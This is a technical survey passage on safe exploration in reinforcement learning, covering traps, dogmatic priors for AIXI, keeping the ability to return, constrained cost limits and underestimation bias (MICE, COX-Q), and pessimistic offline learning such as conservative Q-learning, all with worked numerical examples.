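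Stopping is reasonable here because the prior is reasonable. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unreasonable prior can also lead an agent to do nothing. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment some prior probability and then maximises its expected return. For any computable policy π, the paper constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow π.

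The construction adds an environment that behaves as the agent would otherwise expect while the agent follows π. The first time the agent deviates, it goes to hell, where the reward is 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives this environment 1/ε times as much weight as all the agent's ordinary beliefs together, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. Even if it would otherwise expect the maximum reward for deviating, the expected value of deviating is at most 0.01/1.01 of the maximum, or just under 1%. Following π has the same value as under the ordinary beliefs, so the agent follows π for as long as it expects to get more than 1% of the maximum by doing so.

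While the agent follows π, experience never lowers the probability it assigns to hell, because the added environment predicts exactly the same observations as the agent's ordinary beliefs. The greedy learners of the previous section could get stuck on a decoy for a similar reason, but they ignored the value of information. AIXI gets stuck even though it takes that value fully into account.

Leike and Hutter also prove that, however bad π is, a suitable prior can bring AIXI's value as close as we like to π's value in every environment. We can therefore infer very little about an agent's return from Bayes optimality alone. When a reader asked why Bayes optimality shouldn't be the goal, Cohen answered that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and staying safe better than an asymptotically optimal one, but that nothing guarantees it is the right balance.

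According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding exploration to AIXI, for example with Thompson sampling, can reduce the problem. But this brings back the first danger, because Thompson sampling is one of the methods that end up trying everything.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

When some mistakes cannot be undone, an exploring agent could limit itself to places it can return from. Moldovan and Abbeel use this idea in their safety requirement, which says that whenever someone calls the agent back, it must be able to get home with at least a chosen probability.

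Their requirement applies to whole policies, and they explain why simpler versions fail:

- A list of safe states or actions isn't enough, because the danger can depend on how often the agent takes an action. If a ledge gives way one time in ten, a rover that crosses it once has a 90% chance of being fine, but one that crosses it seven times has only a 48% chance.
- It isn't enough to know that some way back exists. If the agent knows that exactly one of two roads leads home, but not which one, it may still take the wrong road.
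- The agent can't plan with the average of the possible environments. Suppose a door on the way home is either always open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the average environment, each push opens the door half the time, so ten pushes almost always succeed. In reality, the agent is locked out half the time, however often it pushes.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets their requirement is NP-hard in general, so they use a stricter requirement that is easier to check. The agent plans with the average environment but subtracts a penalty for each move whose outcome is uncertain. With this penalty, the calculated probability of getting home is never higher than the true probability, so any policy that meets the stricter requirement also meets the original one. The agent first works out the best way home from every state, then finds the most informative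 way to explore that keeps the calculated probability high enough.

The stricter test rules out some acceptable policies. In one small grid world, an agent that went down a step could get back up unless an unseen square had one particular height out of five, so its chance of returning was 80%. The penalty doubled the estimated risk from 20% to 40%, so the agent made the move only if the required probability of returning was 60% or lower.

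The researchers also simulated a rover on two square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
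|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the safe explorers, those that accepted more risk learned more. Replacing the penalty with a plain average of the possible environments did as badly as having no safety requirement. These results come from one area of terrain and measure information rather than return, but they show that caution can speed up exploration when there are traps.

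Requiring an agent to always be able to go back also prevents permanent changes that are good. Such an agent would never press the button, even with p = 0.99, because neither kind of button lets it go back. Its average regret would be 0.495 per step, whereas pressing immediately would reduce it to 0.005.

The way back to safety also has to work in practice. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), simulated robots had a separate recovery policy that took over in dangerous states. It succeeded at least 97% of the time for two of the robots, but only 70% to 91% of the time for the third, called Ant. With the Ant, two earlier methods that relied on recovery repeatedly put it in dangerous states, fell tens of thousands of times and never learned the task. The paper's own method reached the target in all ten runs, with about a tenth as many falls. Because the Ant was simulated, it could start again after each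 fall.

### Expanding what the agent knows to be safe

Kosoy instead proposes calling an action safe if it doesn't lower the best long-run average reward the agent can still achieve. Pressing a good button is therefore safe, even though the agent can't undo it. Waiting is safe whether the button is good or bad, because the agent can still press a good one later.

In this proposal, each hypothesis about the environment comes with a list of safe actions, including at least one optimal action for every state. The agent chooses at random among the actions that are on the list of every hypothesis it still considers possible. Once it has learned how those actions work, it discards the hypotheses that don't fit. More actions may then be on all the remaining lists, and the agent continues exploring with those as well.

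With the manual, reading and waiting are safe under both hypotheses. The agent reads at some point, discards one hypothesis, and then knows whether it can safely press the button. Without the manual, it keeps waiting. Kosoy argues that a computer could efficiently check whether the safe set will grow enough for the agent to find an optimal policy, even though checking learnability in general is NP-hard. How much return the agent would lose in the process is an open question.

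The same approach might help with mistakes that are reversible but take very long to recover from. The regret bounds for optimistic agents depend on the diameter, so even one very slow recovery weakens them. Kosoy suspects that treating such mistakes almost like traps would give better bounds.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents a working algorithm built on a related idea. The agent starts in a set of states it knows to be safe. It also knows where each move leads, but it has to learn from noisy measurements how rewarding and how safe each state is. The algorithm assumes that safety changes by at most a known amount L per unit of distance, which lets the agent judge whether a state is safe before entering it.

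Suppose L is 0.08 and neighbouring squares are one unit apart. If the agent's lowest plausible estimate for a square is 0.1 above the safety threshold, its neighbours must be safe too. If the estimate is only 0.05 above, the agent needs more measurements before it can be sure. The agent also enters a new square only if it can get there from the current safe set and return. Once its estimates are precise enough throughout the safe set, it stops exploring for safety and pursues reward within that set.

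Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and ends up with a discounted return within 2β/(1 − γ) of the best policy in the safe space. β bounds the error in the agent's estimates, so the guarantee has the same form as Singh and Yee's limit on the loss from inaccurate values. More data can't reduce β to zero, because the agent estimates each square partly from its neighbours, which leaves a bias. At the settings used in the experiments, the guarantee still allows a loss of 0.16 per step.

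In a simulation on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, where a sixth of the squares were too steep, the agent never entered an unsafe square, while an older method entered one. But the guarantee covers only rewards inside the safe space. If the best site lies beyond a band of steep ground, the agent will never reach it. The guarantee also requires the smoothness assumption to be true, and that assumption would not help with the button because there is no slightly weaker button to test first.

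### Learning when to do nothing

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask what an agent can do without a mentor when a single action could lose more reward than the agent can ever recover. In each round, the agent sees a new situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing brings a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The policy works in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what reward committing would have brought.

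Liaw and Plaut first prove that an agent can't simply start by trying things out. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, any algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. This includes standard bandit algorithms, which begin by trying every option once.

Caution isn't always enough either. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L = 1, and every situation is at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one. If committing brings 1 every time, an agent that always abstains misses out on 1,000 in total. But committing might instead bring −999, and then a single attempt loses 999. As in the button example, the agent can't tell which is true without trying, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

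Their algorithm falls between these extremes. It always abstains when a situation is further than ln T from the familiar one, where T is the number of rounds. Within that distance, it divides the situations into small cells and commits in each cell until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. For a million rounds the distance is about 14, so with L = 1 a mistake within it loses roughly 13, which the agent can tolerate.

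If the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows, but it can do so very slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the loss from abstaining beyond the boundary, total regret grows like T^(2/3) when one number describes each situation and like T^(11/12) when ten numbers do.

The algorithm also relies on every loss being finite. An agent can't make up for a loss of a million in a thousand rounds, but it could in a billion. It could never recover from a true trap, and Liaw and Plaut leave that case to future work.

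## Why do learners break safety limits while they are learning?

Many accidents do damage without permanently trapping the agent. Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates this with the cliff walk, in which an agent that falls gets a reward of −100 and returns to the start. The notes *Temporal Difference Learning* describe a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right, and a cliff in the ten squares between them. Each step that doesn't end in a fall has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, for a return of −13.

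Q-learning finds the right values for this route, but the agent keeps falling. The Q-learning update values each square as if the agent took the best action from then on. However, the agent takes a random action on 10% of steps, and a quarter of those are steps down. This gives it a 2.5% chance of falling from each of the ten squares along the edge, so it falls on about 22% of passes (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

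SARSA, another standard method, uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Because the next action a′ is sometimes a step over the edge, SARSA learns lower values for the squares beside the cliff and takes a longer route through the upper part of the grid. The route along the top row takes 17 steps, only 4 more than the shortest route, whereas falls reduce the reward of an agent on the edge by more than 20 points per pass. In the book's graph of 500 episodes, SARSA's total reward settles at roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning's at roughly −50.

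If the agent gradually stops exploring, both methods end up with the shortest route. By a rough count, an agent that takes random actions at a rate ε loses about 250ε of reward per pass to falls, while staying one row higher takes 2 extra steps, so the edge is the better route only once ε is below about 0.8%. Until then, Q-learning's estimates are correct for the optimal policy but too high for the policy the agent is following. SARSA doesn't have this problem, but it also has to fall several times before it learns to keep away from the edge.

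### Learning under a cost limit

In the cliff walk, the designer has to decide in advance how many points a fall should cost. A constrained Markov decision process instead keeps harm separate from reward. Each step brings a reward r and a cost c, which is never negative, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep the expected total cost within a limit d:

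maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

The agent learns cost estimates in much the same way as value estimates, usually with a second neural network called the cost critic.

A policy can stay within such a limit and still do some harm. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses simulated running robots that incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit, with a limit of 5 on the average cost per episode of 1,000 steps. A robot stays within the cost limit if it speeds on five steps of every episode, or if it never speeds in nine episodes and speeds on 50 steps in the tenth.

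For safe exploration, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every policy the agent uses during learning to be safe, whereas safe reinforcement learning in general may require this only of the final policy.

A common way to enforce the limit is to charge the agent an adjustable fine. The agent maximises

Q_R − λ(Q_C − d),

where Q_R is the value estimate for reward, Q_C is the cost estimate and λ is the size of the fine per unit of cost. If the estimated cost is above the limit, λ goes up. If it is below, λ goes down.

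*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes errors in cost estimates more harmful than errors in reward estimates. If the limit is 25 and every cost estimate is 6 too low, a policy with a true cost of 31 appears to meet the limit.

| Action | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | 5 | 20 | 14 |
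| Drive fast | 8 | 30 | 24 |

The cost estimates are still in the right order, but driving fast now looks permitted. If the agent drives fast, it will also lower the fine when it should raise it. An error of 6 in both rewards would have changed nothing, just like the 5 added to both estimates in the first section. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same contrast for agents that learn from a fixed set of data.

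### Why dangerous actions look permitted

When an agent tries to reduce its costs, it favours the actions with the lowest cost estimates. The lowest of several noisy estimates is too low on average, just as the highest is too high. Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true cost of 30, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest estimate then averages 22.3. If the limit is 25, the agent will usually find an action that looks permitted, although all ten break the limit. Bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states, so the actions that lead to the dangerous state also start to look safe.

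An agent is drawn to actions whose cost it underestimates, just as it is drawn to actions whose reward it overestimates, so further experience tends to correct both errors. But the agent does harm each time it gathers the evidence it needs to correct an underestimated cost, whereas with an overestimated reward it only gets less than it expected.

Wu and colleagues measured the error in the cost estimates of SAC-Lag, a version of Soft Actor-Critic with an adjustable penalty for cost. They ran the current policy for 100 episodes at a time and compared the average cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks they show, the estimates were far too low and the agent often broke the limit. SAC-Lag is off-policy, meaning it also learns from data collected by its earlier policies. Such data make estimation harder because they may contain few of the situations the current policy encounters.

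Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the same bias in two standard on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's data. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits how far the policy can change in each update, and PID Lagrangian adjusts the penalty for unsafe behaviour as a thermostat controls a heater. The researchers compared each method's cost estimates with the true costs, which they obtained by averaging over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. In several environments, both methods' estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training.

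### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues propose a remedy, MICE, that raises the estimated cost of states that resemble those where the agent recently incurred a cost. They compare this to people's vivid memories of frightening events.

The method stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited, in a compressed form. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an added cost:

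c_I = √( Σᵢ ξ/(lᵢ² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001,

where lᵢ is the distance to the i-th of them. If all ten are identical to the new state, the added cost is √10, or about 3.2. If they are all at a distance of 0.1, it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.1. MICE then rescales these numbers to keep training stable.

The critic's target is the ordinary cost plus β·c_I plus the discounted cost estimate for what follows. The factor β corrects the bias. After each update, the method compares the cost estimate with the true cost and sets

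β ← max{ γⁿ(β − α·error/c_I), 0 },

where n is the number of updates so far, α is the learning rate and the error is the estimate minus the true cost. Leaving aside the factor γⁿ, suppose β = 1, α = 0.1 and c_I = 0.5. If the estimate is 2 too low, β rises to 1.4, and if it is 2 too high, β falls to 0.6. The true cost is unknown in practice, so MICE uses the costs that the current policy incurs in its own episodes.

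The researchers tested MICE on eight simulated tasks. In four of them, a small robot or a car had to reach goals among hazards or drive in circles without crossing a boundary. In the other four, a robot had to run forward without exceeding a speed limit. Each method trained for 10 million steps, with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. MICE broke the limit much less than the earlier methods, and its return was usually similar or higher. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Two methods designed for zero violations, Saute and Simmer, were about as safe there but had lower returns. PID Lagrangian had a higher return than MICE in one running task but exceeded the limit.

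MICE's cost estimates also moved close to the true costs. Gao and colleagues compared MICE with a reversed form of clipped double Q-learning, which trains two cost critics and uses the higher estimate. This method reduced the underestimation in two navigation tasks but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to the two networks changing slowly, which keeps their errors correlated.

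Raising every cost estimate by the same amount worked less well than using the memory. When the researchers replaced the memory's added cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, returns fell, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant doesn't help the agent tell safe states from dangerous ones, whereas the memory adds the most cost near places where something has already gone wrong.

### Where does the minimum enter?

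Gao and colleagues first explain the underestimation with a version of Q-learning whose target contains the lowest cost estimate in the next state. But the critics in MICE and in the two methods they measured evaluate the current policy, as SARSA does, so they average over the actions that the policy takes instead of using the lowest estimate. Averaging estimates with zero-mean noise does not make them too low.

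The minimum has to enter through the choice of policy. Wu and colleagues explicitly introduce it this way, and Gao and colleagues give another such argument, adapted from TD3. Suppose the agent is trying to reduce cost. Let π be the policy that a small update would produce if the agent knew the true costs, and π̂ the policy that it produces from the estimates.

1. The estimated cost of π̂ is no higher than the estimated cost of π, because the agent picks π̂ for its low estimated cost.
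2. The estimated cost of π is no higher than its true cost, provided the critic isn't too high on average for π.
3. The true cost of π is no higher than the true cost of π̂, because π is the better policy when judged by true costs.

So the estimated cost of π̂ is no higher than its true cost, and usually lower. The second step is an assumption that fails if the critic is already pessimistic enough.

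The size of this effect depends on how much the agent cares about cost when it chooses. Suppose two actions have equal true rewards and equal true costs, and all four estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent takes the action with the higher Q_R − λQ_C, the cost estimate of the chosen action is too low by

0.56 · λ/√(1 + λ²)

on average. This is 0 when there is no fine, 0.40 when λ = 1 and 0.55 when λ = 5. The bias should therefore be worst when the fine is high, which is typically after the agent has broken the limit. Gao and colleagues also describe the underestimation as occurring particularly during violations.

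Still, choosing estimates that are low by chance may not be the main cause of the measured underestimation. CPO and PID Lagrangian collect new episodes after each policy change and retrain the critic on them, which should remove much of the error from that choice. A critic that lags behind a policy as it moves into more dangerous places would also produce estimates that are too low, even without taking a minimum.

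Rare costs are another possible cause. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of leading to a cost of 100. An agent that has tried it 50 times has a 61% chance of having seen no accident, in which case its average cost so far is 0. These averages are unbiased over many runs because the runs with an accident overestimate the cost. But most agents underestimate the danger, and they are the ones that keep taking the action.

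A critic's initial values can also make its cost estimates too low. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues apply Karimpanal and colleagues' argument about initial errors to costs. They argue that estimates in dangerous states probably start too low, so raising them helps them reach the true values sooner. MICE could therefore work even if taking the minimum causes little of the bias.

It also matters whether the estimates are too low everywhere or only in some states. To check the limit before an update, MICE takes the current policy's cost, which the agent can measure from its episodes, and adds the change that the critic predicts. Ignoring MICE's added cost, the prediction for a single step is

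c + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s),

where V_C is the estimated future cost from a state. If V_C is 6 too low in every state, the term that the agent subtracts is too small by 6, while the term that it adds is too small by only 6γ. The predicted cost therefore goes up slightly, which makes the check stricter. Danger looks permitted under this check only if the underestimate is larger in the dangerous states than in the states that lead to them. The measurements of average bias don't settle whether that was so, but the memory corrects this kind of error in particular.

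### What the guarantees assume

Gao and colleagues prove that MICE's cost estimates converge to the optimal values. The theorem's first condition is that the agent samples every action in every state infinitely many times. In the cliff walk, the agent would have to keep stepping off the cliff from every square along the edge. If some falls were permanent, it could not meet this condition. The theorem therefore shows that the estimates eventually become accurate, but it does not limit the harm done in the meantime. It also assumes that the agent stores its estimates in a table, whereas the experiments used neural networks.

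The proof relies on the factor γⁿ, which shrinks the added penalty toward zero over n updates. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.00004 after 1,000. The protection that the memory gives therefore fades along with the bias it adds.

Another problem arises if "optimal" means the lowest cost that any policy could achieve. Suppose driving carefully costs 0 and driving fast costs 10, and the agent drives fast half the time because it earns more reward that way. The lowest achievable cost is 0, but the agent's average cost is 5. Even with no noise, an estimate of 0 would be too low for checking the limit because, as in the cliff walk, it describes a more careful policy than the one in use. MICE's update averages over the agent's own actions, so for a fixed policy, it would settle on the correct value of 5 once the added cost has faded.

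A second theorem does concern violations during training. It says that after each update, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d − I + √(2φ)·γε/(1 − γ)²,

where I is the total added cost that the new policy can expect from the memory and φ limits how far the policy can change. ε is the largest amount by which a single action from the new policy would change the expected cost in any state, averaged over the actions it might take. With the settings in the experiments, φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400ε. If ε is only 0.1 and the limit is 25, the theorem allows a cost of 165 − I. When each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway. The bound is lower than the corresponding one for CPO, because of I, but the low number of violations in the experiments is much better evidence for MICE than the theorem is.

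MICE adds a state to its memory only after a policy has visited it and incurred a cost, so the agent gets no warning before its first accident of each kind. This may be acceptable if the accident is minor, such as a scraped bumper, but the memory can't help an agent that is already in a trap. If the memory holds only the previous policy's unsafe states, as a literal reading of the design implies, a policy that avoids a hazard completely also leaves no record of it for the next policy.

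Gao and colleagues suggest that for tasks like driving, where unsafe experience can do serious harm, designers could fill the agent's memory with existing data before it starts learning. The agent would then learn from others' accidents, as long as they resemble those it might cause. Without such data, some failures may be unavoidable. The 2020 paper *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* considers it probably impossible to learn complex skills without any failures, and aims instead to limit the number of catastrophic ones.

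### How many accidents it takes to learn

COX-Q, an off-policy method by Li, Kooij and Spaan, is designed to control the cost of exploration directly. It explores optimistically, by shifting its actions towards those that might bring more reward. If the estimated cost is already above the limit, it searches for a direction that both raises reward and lowers cost. If the estimated cost is below the limit, it shortens the shift so that the estimate doesn't go over. For example, if the limit is 10, the estimate is 8 and the cost rises by 4 per unit of shift, the shift can be at most half a unit.

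This only works if the estimate is accurate. If the true cost in the example is 11 instead of 8, the agent is already over the limit and will go further over it. Li and colleagues note that early in training, when the critics have little data, the method doesn't effectively control the cost incurred while collecting more.

In Li and colleagues' speed-limit tasks, where a robot learns at every step whether it is going too fast, COX-Q kept the cost of exploration near or below the limit, especially in the middle and late stages of training. In their navigation tasks, where an agent incurs a cost only when it meets one of a few hazards, the critics at first underestimated the cost, and the agents broke the limit in both training and tests. Removing the careful exploration rule made little difference in these tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, the main obstacle is underestimating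 them, not how the agent explores. They propose, among other remedies, replaying the most informative experiences more often.

The researchers also trained simulated cars to deal with other traffic. They counted collisions and departures from the road over 512,000 training steps, leaving out the first 5,120, and then tested each final policy 2,000 times. These are the results for an intersection without traffic lights:

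| Method | Unsafe events during training | Collisions in 2,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 4,969 | 183 |
| SACLag | 1,755 | 33 |
| CAL (Wu and colleagues' method) | 739 | 23 |
| TQC-ORAC (optimistic exploration without a cost limit) | 3,589 | 18 |
| COX-Q | 1,123 | 12 |

The method with the fewest collisions in testing was not the safest during training. COX-Q had about half as many test collisions as CAL but 52% more unsafe events during training. TQC-ORAC's final policy was also safer than CAL's, but its training produced nearly five times as many unsafe events as CAL's. Each method was trained only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

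CPPOPID did worst on both measures, even though it learns the values of the policy it follows, as SARSA does. That was enough of an advantage in a grid with 48 squares, but on-policy methods need much more data in harder tasks, and the learner can crash in each additional episode.

No agent had a realistic chance of staying within the cost limit during training. Li and colleagues set the limit at 0.01, with a cost of 10 per accident, and expected the cars to stay above it while collecting data. Even COX-Q's final policy crashed or left the road in 14 of the 2,000 tests at the intersection, so its average cost per test was 0.07 before discounting, seven times the limit.

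In theory, an agent can confine its violations to the start of learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an algorithm that begins with an estimation phase, in which its policies may break the limit by a bounded amount. With high probability, every policy it uses after that phase is safe. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the length of the phase doesn't depend on how long the agent runs afterwards, so the average violation per episode goes to zero as the agent runs for longer. But the bound on that length grows with the square of the number of states, and the agent may break the limit throughout the phase.

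## What does deliberate pessimism buy, and what does it cost?

Most of the underestimates described so far arose by accident, for example because an action started badly and the learner rarely tried it again. A designer can also make a learner underestimate on purpose. A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each action's estimate before choosing, and the penalty is larger when the estimate is more uncertain.

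The confidence bounds described earlier added a bonus of √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) after n tries. A pessimist can subtract the same amount. In the earlier example with δ = 0.01, the bonus led an optimist to prefer an action that averaged 0.4 over 5 tries to one that averaged 0.5 over 500. A pessimist scores these actions at −0.96 and 0.36, so it chooses the second. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the same uncertainty that may lead optimists to favour rarely tried actions leads pessimists to rule them out.

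### Learning from a fixed data set

Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a good policy from recorded data, such as hospital treatment records or human driving, without letting the learner act. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an ordinary agent can correct an overestimate by trying the action. An offline learner can't, so its policy drifts towards the actions with the most inflated estimates and stays there.

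More data of the same kind may not help a greedy learner. Suppose the data contain 1,000 tries of an action worth 1 and a single try of each of 100 actions worth 0, all with normal noise of variance 1. The highest of the 100 single results averages about 2.5, so a greedy learner almost certainly picks a worthless action, and would even with a million tries of the good one. A pessimistic learner with δ = 0.01 subtracts 3.03 from each single result and 0.10 from the good action's average, and picks a worthless action only about 0.4% of the time.

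Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general limit on the loss. Let f(π) be the true return of a policy, f̂(π) its estimate and π\* the optimal policy. The policy with the highest estimate then loses at most

min_π { [f(π\*) − f(π)] + [f(π) − f̂(π)] } + max_π { f̂(π) − f(π) }.

The first term is small if there is at least one good policy that the learner doesn't greatly underestimate, but the second is small only if the learner doesn't greatly overestimate any policy. Pessimism lets the first term grow in order to shrink the second. The earlier table of a million Q-values showed the same asymmetry.

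Buckman and colleagues expect greedy learners to do badly on most real problems. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and a data set is usually informative about only a few policies, so the most overestimated policy is probably a bad one.

### What the data must cover

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step h, it does the following:

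1. For every state and action, it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a), which with high probability is at least as large as the error in that estimate.
3. It raises negative results to 0 and lowers any that exceed the number of steps left, because no true value can lie outside that range.
4. It chooses the action with the highest result and uses that result as the state's value when it moves back a step.

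With high probability, the resulting policy loses at most

2 Σₕ E_π\*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where the average is over the states and actions that the optimal policy goes through. The policy's true return is at least its estimated return, because the penalties cover the errors. The estimated return is at least as high as the estimate for the optimal policy, because the algorithm takes the highest result at each step. And the estimate for the optimal policy is too low by at most twice its penalties, once for the penalties themselves and once for the errors they cover.

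The data therefore need to cover only what the optimal policy does, even though nobody knows in advance which policy that is. The earlier theorems about average errors required much broader coverage, because they gave no limit on the loss if any policy could reach states missing from the data. In the linear environments that Jin and colleagues study in detail, if the data cover the optimal policy well, the loss shrinks like 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes. If the optimal policy relies on an action that the data barely contain, the penalty on that action is large and the guarantee is of little use.

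The penalty should be no larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls penalties based on the largest possible return overly pessimistic and favours penalties based on how much the outcomes vary. If returns can reach 100 but an action's outcomes have a standard deviation of 5, the second penalty is roughly a twentieth of the first.

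### Conservative Q-learning

A neural network may never see the same state twice, so it has no useful count of how often the data contain each action in each state. According to Kumar and colleagues, methods that estimated uncertainty in other ways had generally not done well on fixed data. Their conservative Q-learning, or CQL, lowers estimates without measuring uncertainty. It repeats these steps:

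1. It draws a batch of recorded steps and computes the usual targets from the rewards and the estimated values of the next states.
2. It adjusts the Q-values to reduce the average of α[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)] + ½[Q(s, a_data) − target]², where a_data is the recorded action and α sets the strength of the penalty.
3. In the actor-critic version, it then adjusts the policy towards actions with high Q-values.

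The squared term fits the Q-values to the targets as usual. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so the first term lowers the Q-values of the actions that look best and raises those of the recorded actions. If the recorded action already looks much better than the others, the two effects nearly cancel.

In a task with a single step, a simpler version of the penalty changes each action's estimate by −α(π/π_data − 1), where π is the action's probability under the learned policy and π_data is its probability in the data. Suppose the data contain action A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the learned policy takes each half the time. The estimate for B falls by 4α and the estimate for A rises by 0.44α. A looks better than it is, but the estimated value of the whole policy falls by 1.78α. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is,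 with high probability, no higher than its true value. This penalty is less pessimistic than one that lowers the estimate of every action.

The tests of CQL used recorded data from simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running half-cheetah. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The table compares CQL with Soft Actor-Critic, which has no special protection against missing data, and with plain imitation of the recorded actions.

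| Data | Soft Actor-Critic | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, random policy | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 |
| Walker, mediocre policy | 0.9 | 6.6 | 79.2 |
| Walker, random and expert policies mixed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91.1 |
| Hopper, expert policy | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |

CQL helped most on mixed data, where it could pick out the good parts and imitation couldn't. On expert-only data from the hopper task, imitation did just as well.

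The researchers also compared the estimated values with the returns the policies then collected. On the mediocre hopper data, CQL's estimate was 7.48 too low. Using the lower of two critics' estimates, the standard remedy when agents can still explore, gave a value 26 trillion too high, and even the lowest of 20 critics' estimates was 885,000 too high.

CQL depends on the quality of the recorded actions because its penalty favours them whether they are good or bad. In tests on the walker and the half-cheetah, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance fell as the proportion of random data rose.

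### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can keep an agent near the states and actions in its data even when the rewards give it no reason to stay there. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them on data in which every reward had been replaced with 0, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. The experiments covered five algorithms, including CQL, on 15 data sets from the hopper, walker and half-cheetah and on 15 tasks for a robot arm.

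On the hopper data, agents trained with wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that collected the data, and sometimes better than agents trained with the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

Recording stops when the hopper falls, so the data don't show what happens next, and a pessimistic agent assumes the worst. Suppose the true reward for hopping is 0.5 per step, the agent trains on −0.5 instead, and γ = 0.99. The agent then values hopping forever at −50. If the lowest possible reward is −1, it values a fall at −100, so it keeps hopping. In these data, longer recordings also have higher true returns.

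Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises whatever reward it is given while staying within the data. For the result to be good, the data need a "positive bias", meaning that every policy that stays within the data and is nearly optimal for the wrong reward must also perform well under the true one. The learner then loses little return and is unlikely to leave the data. This condition holds when an optimal policy collected the data, since following that policy is then the only way to stay within them. It can also hold for data from poor policies if failures end the recordings early.

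Some of the experiments lacked this bias. All the half-cheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate their quality, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. When many different policies had collected the hopper and walker data, agents could stay within the data while behaving well or badly, and they generally needed the true reward to tell the difference. Broader data can therefore improve the best policy a learner can find with the right reward, but also make the learner more vulnerable to a wrong one. ATAC and PSPI, two provably pessimistic methods, generally coped better with wrong rewards than CQL did.

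For the robot arm, each data set contained 10 runs of a scripted policy and 100 runs of the same policy with noise added to its actions. Failed runs ended after 500 steps, and successful runs ended with a signal that the agent could treat as lasting success. Even with wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally matched or beat imitation on goals that were not in the data.

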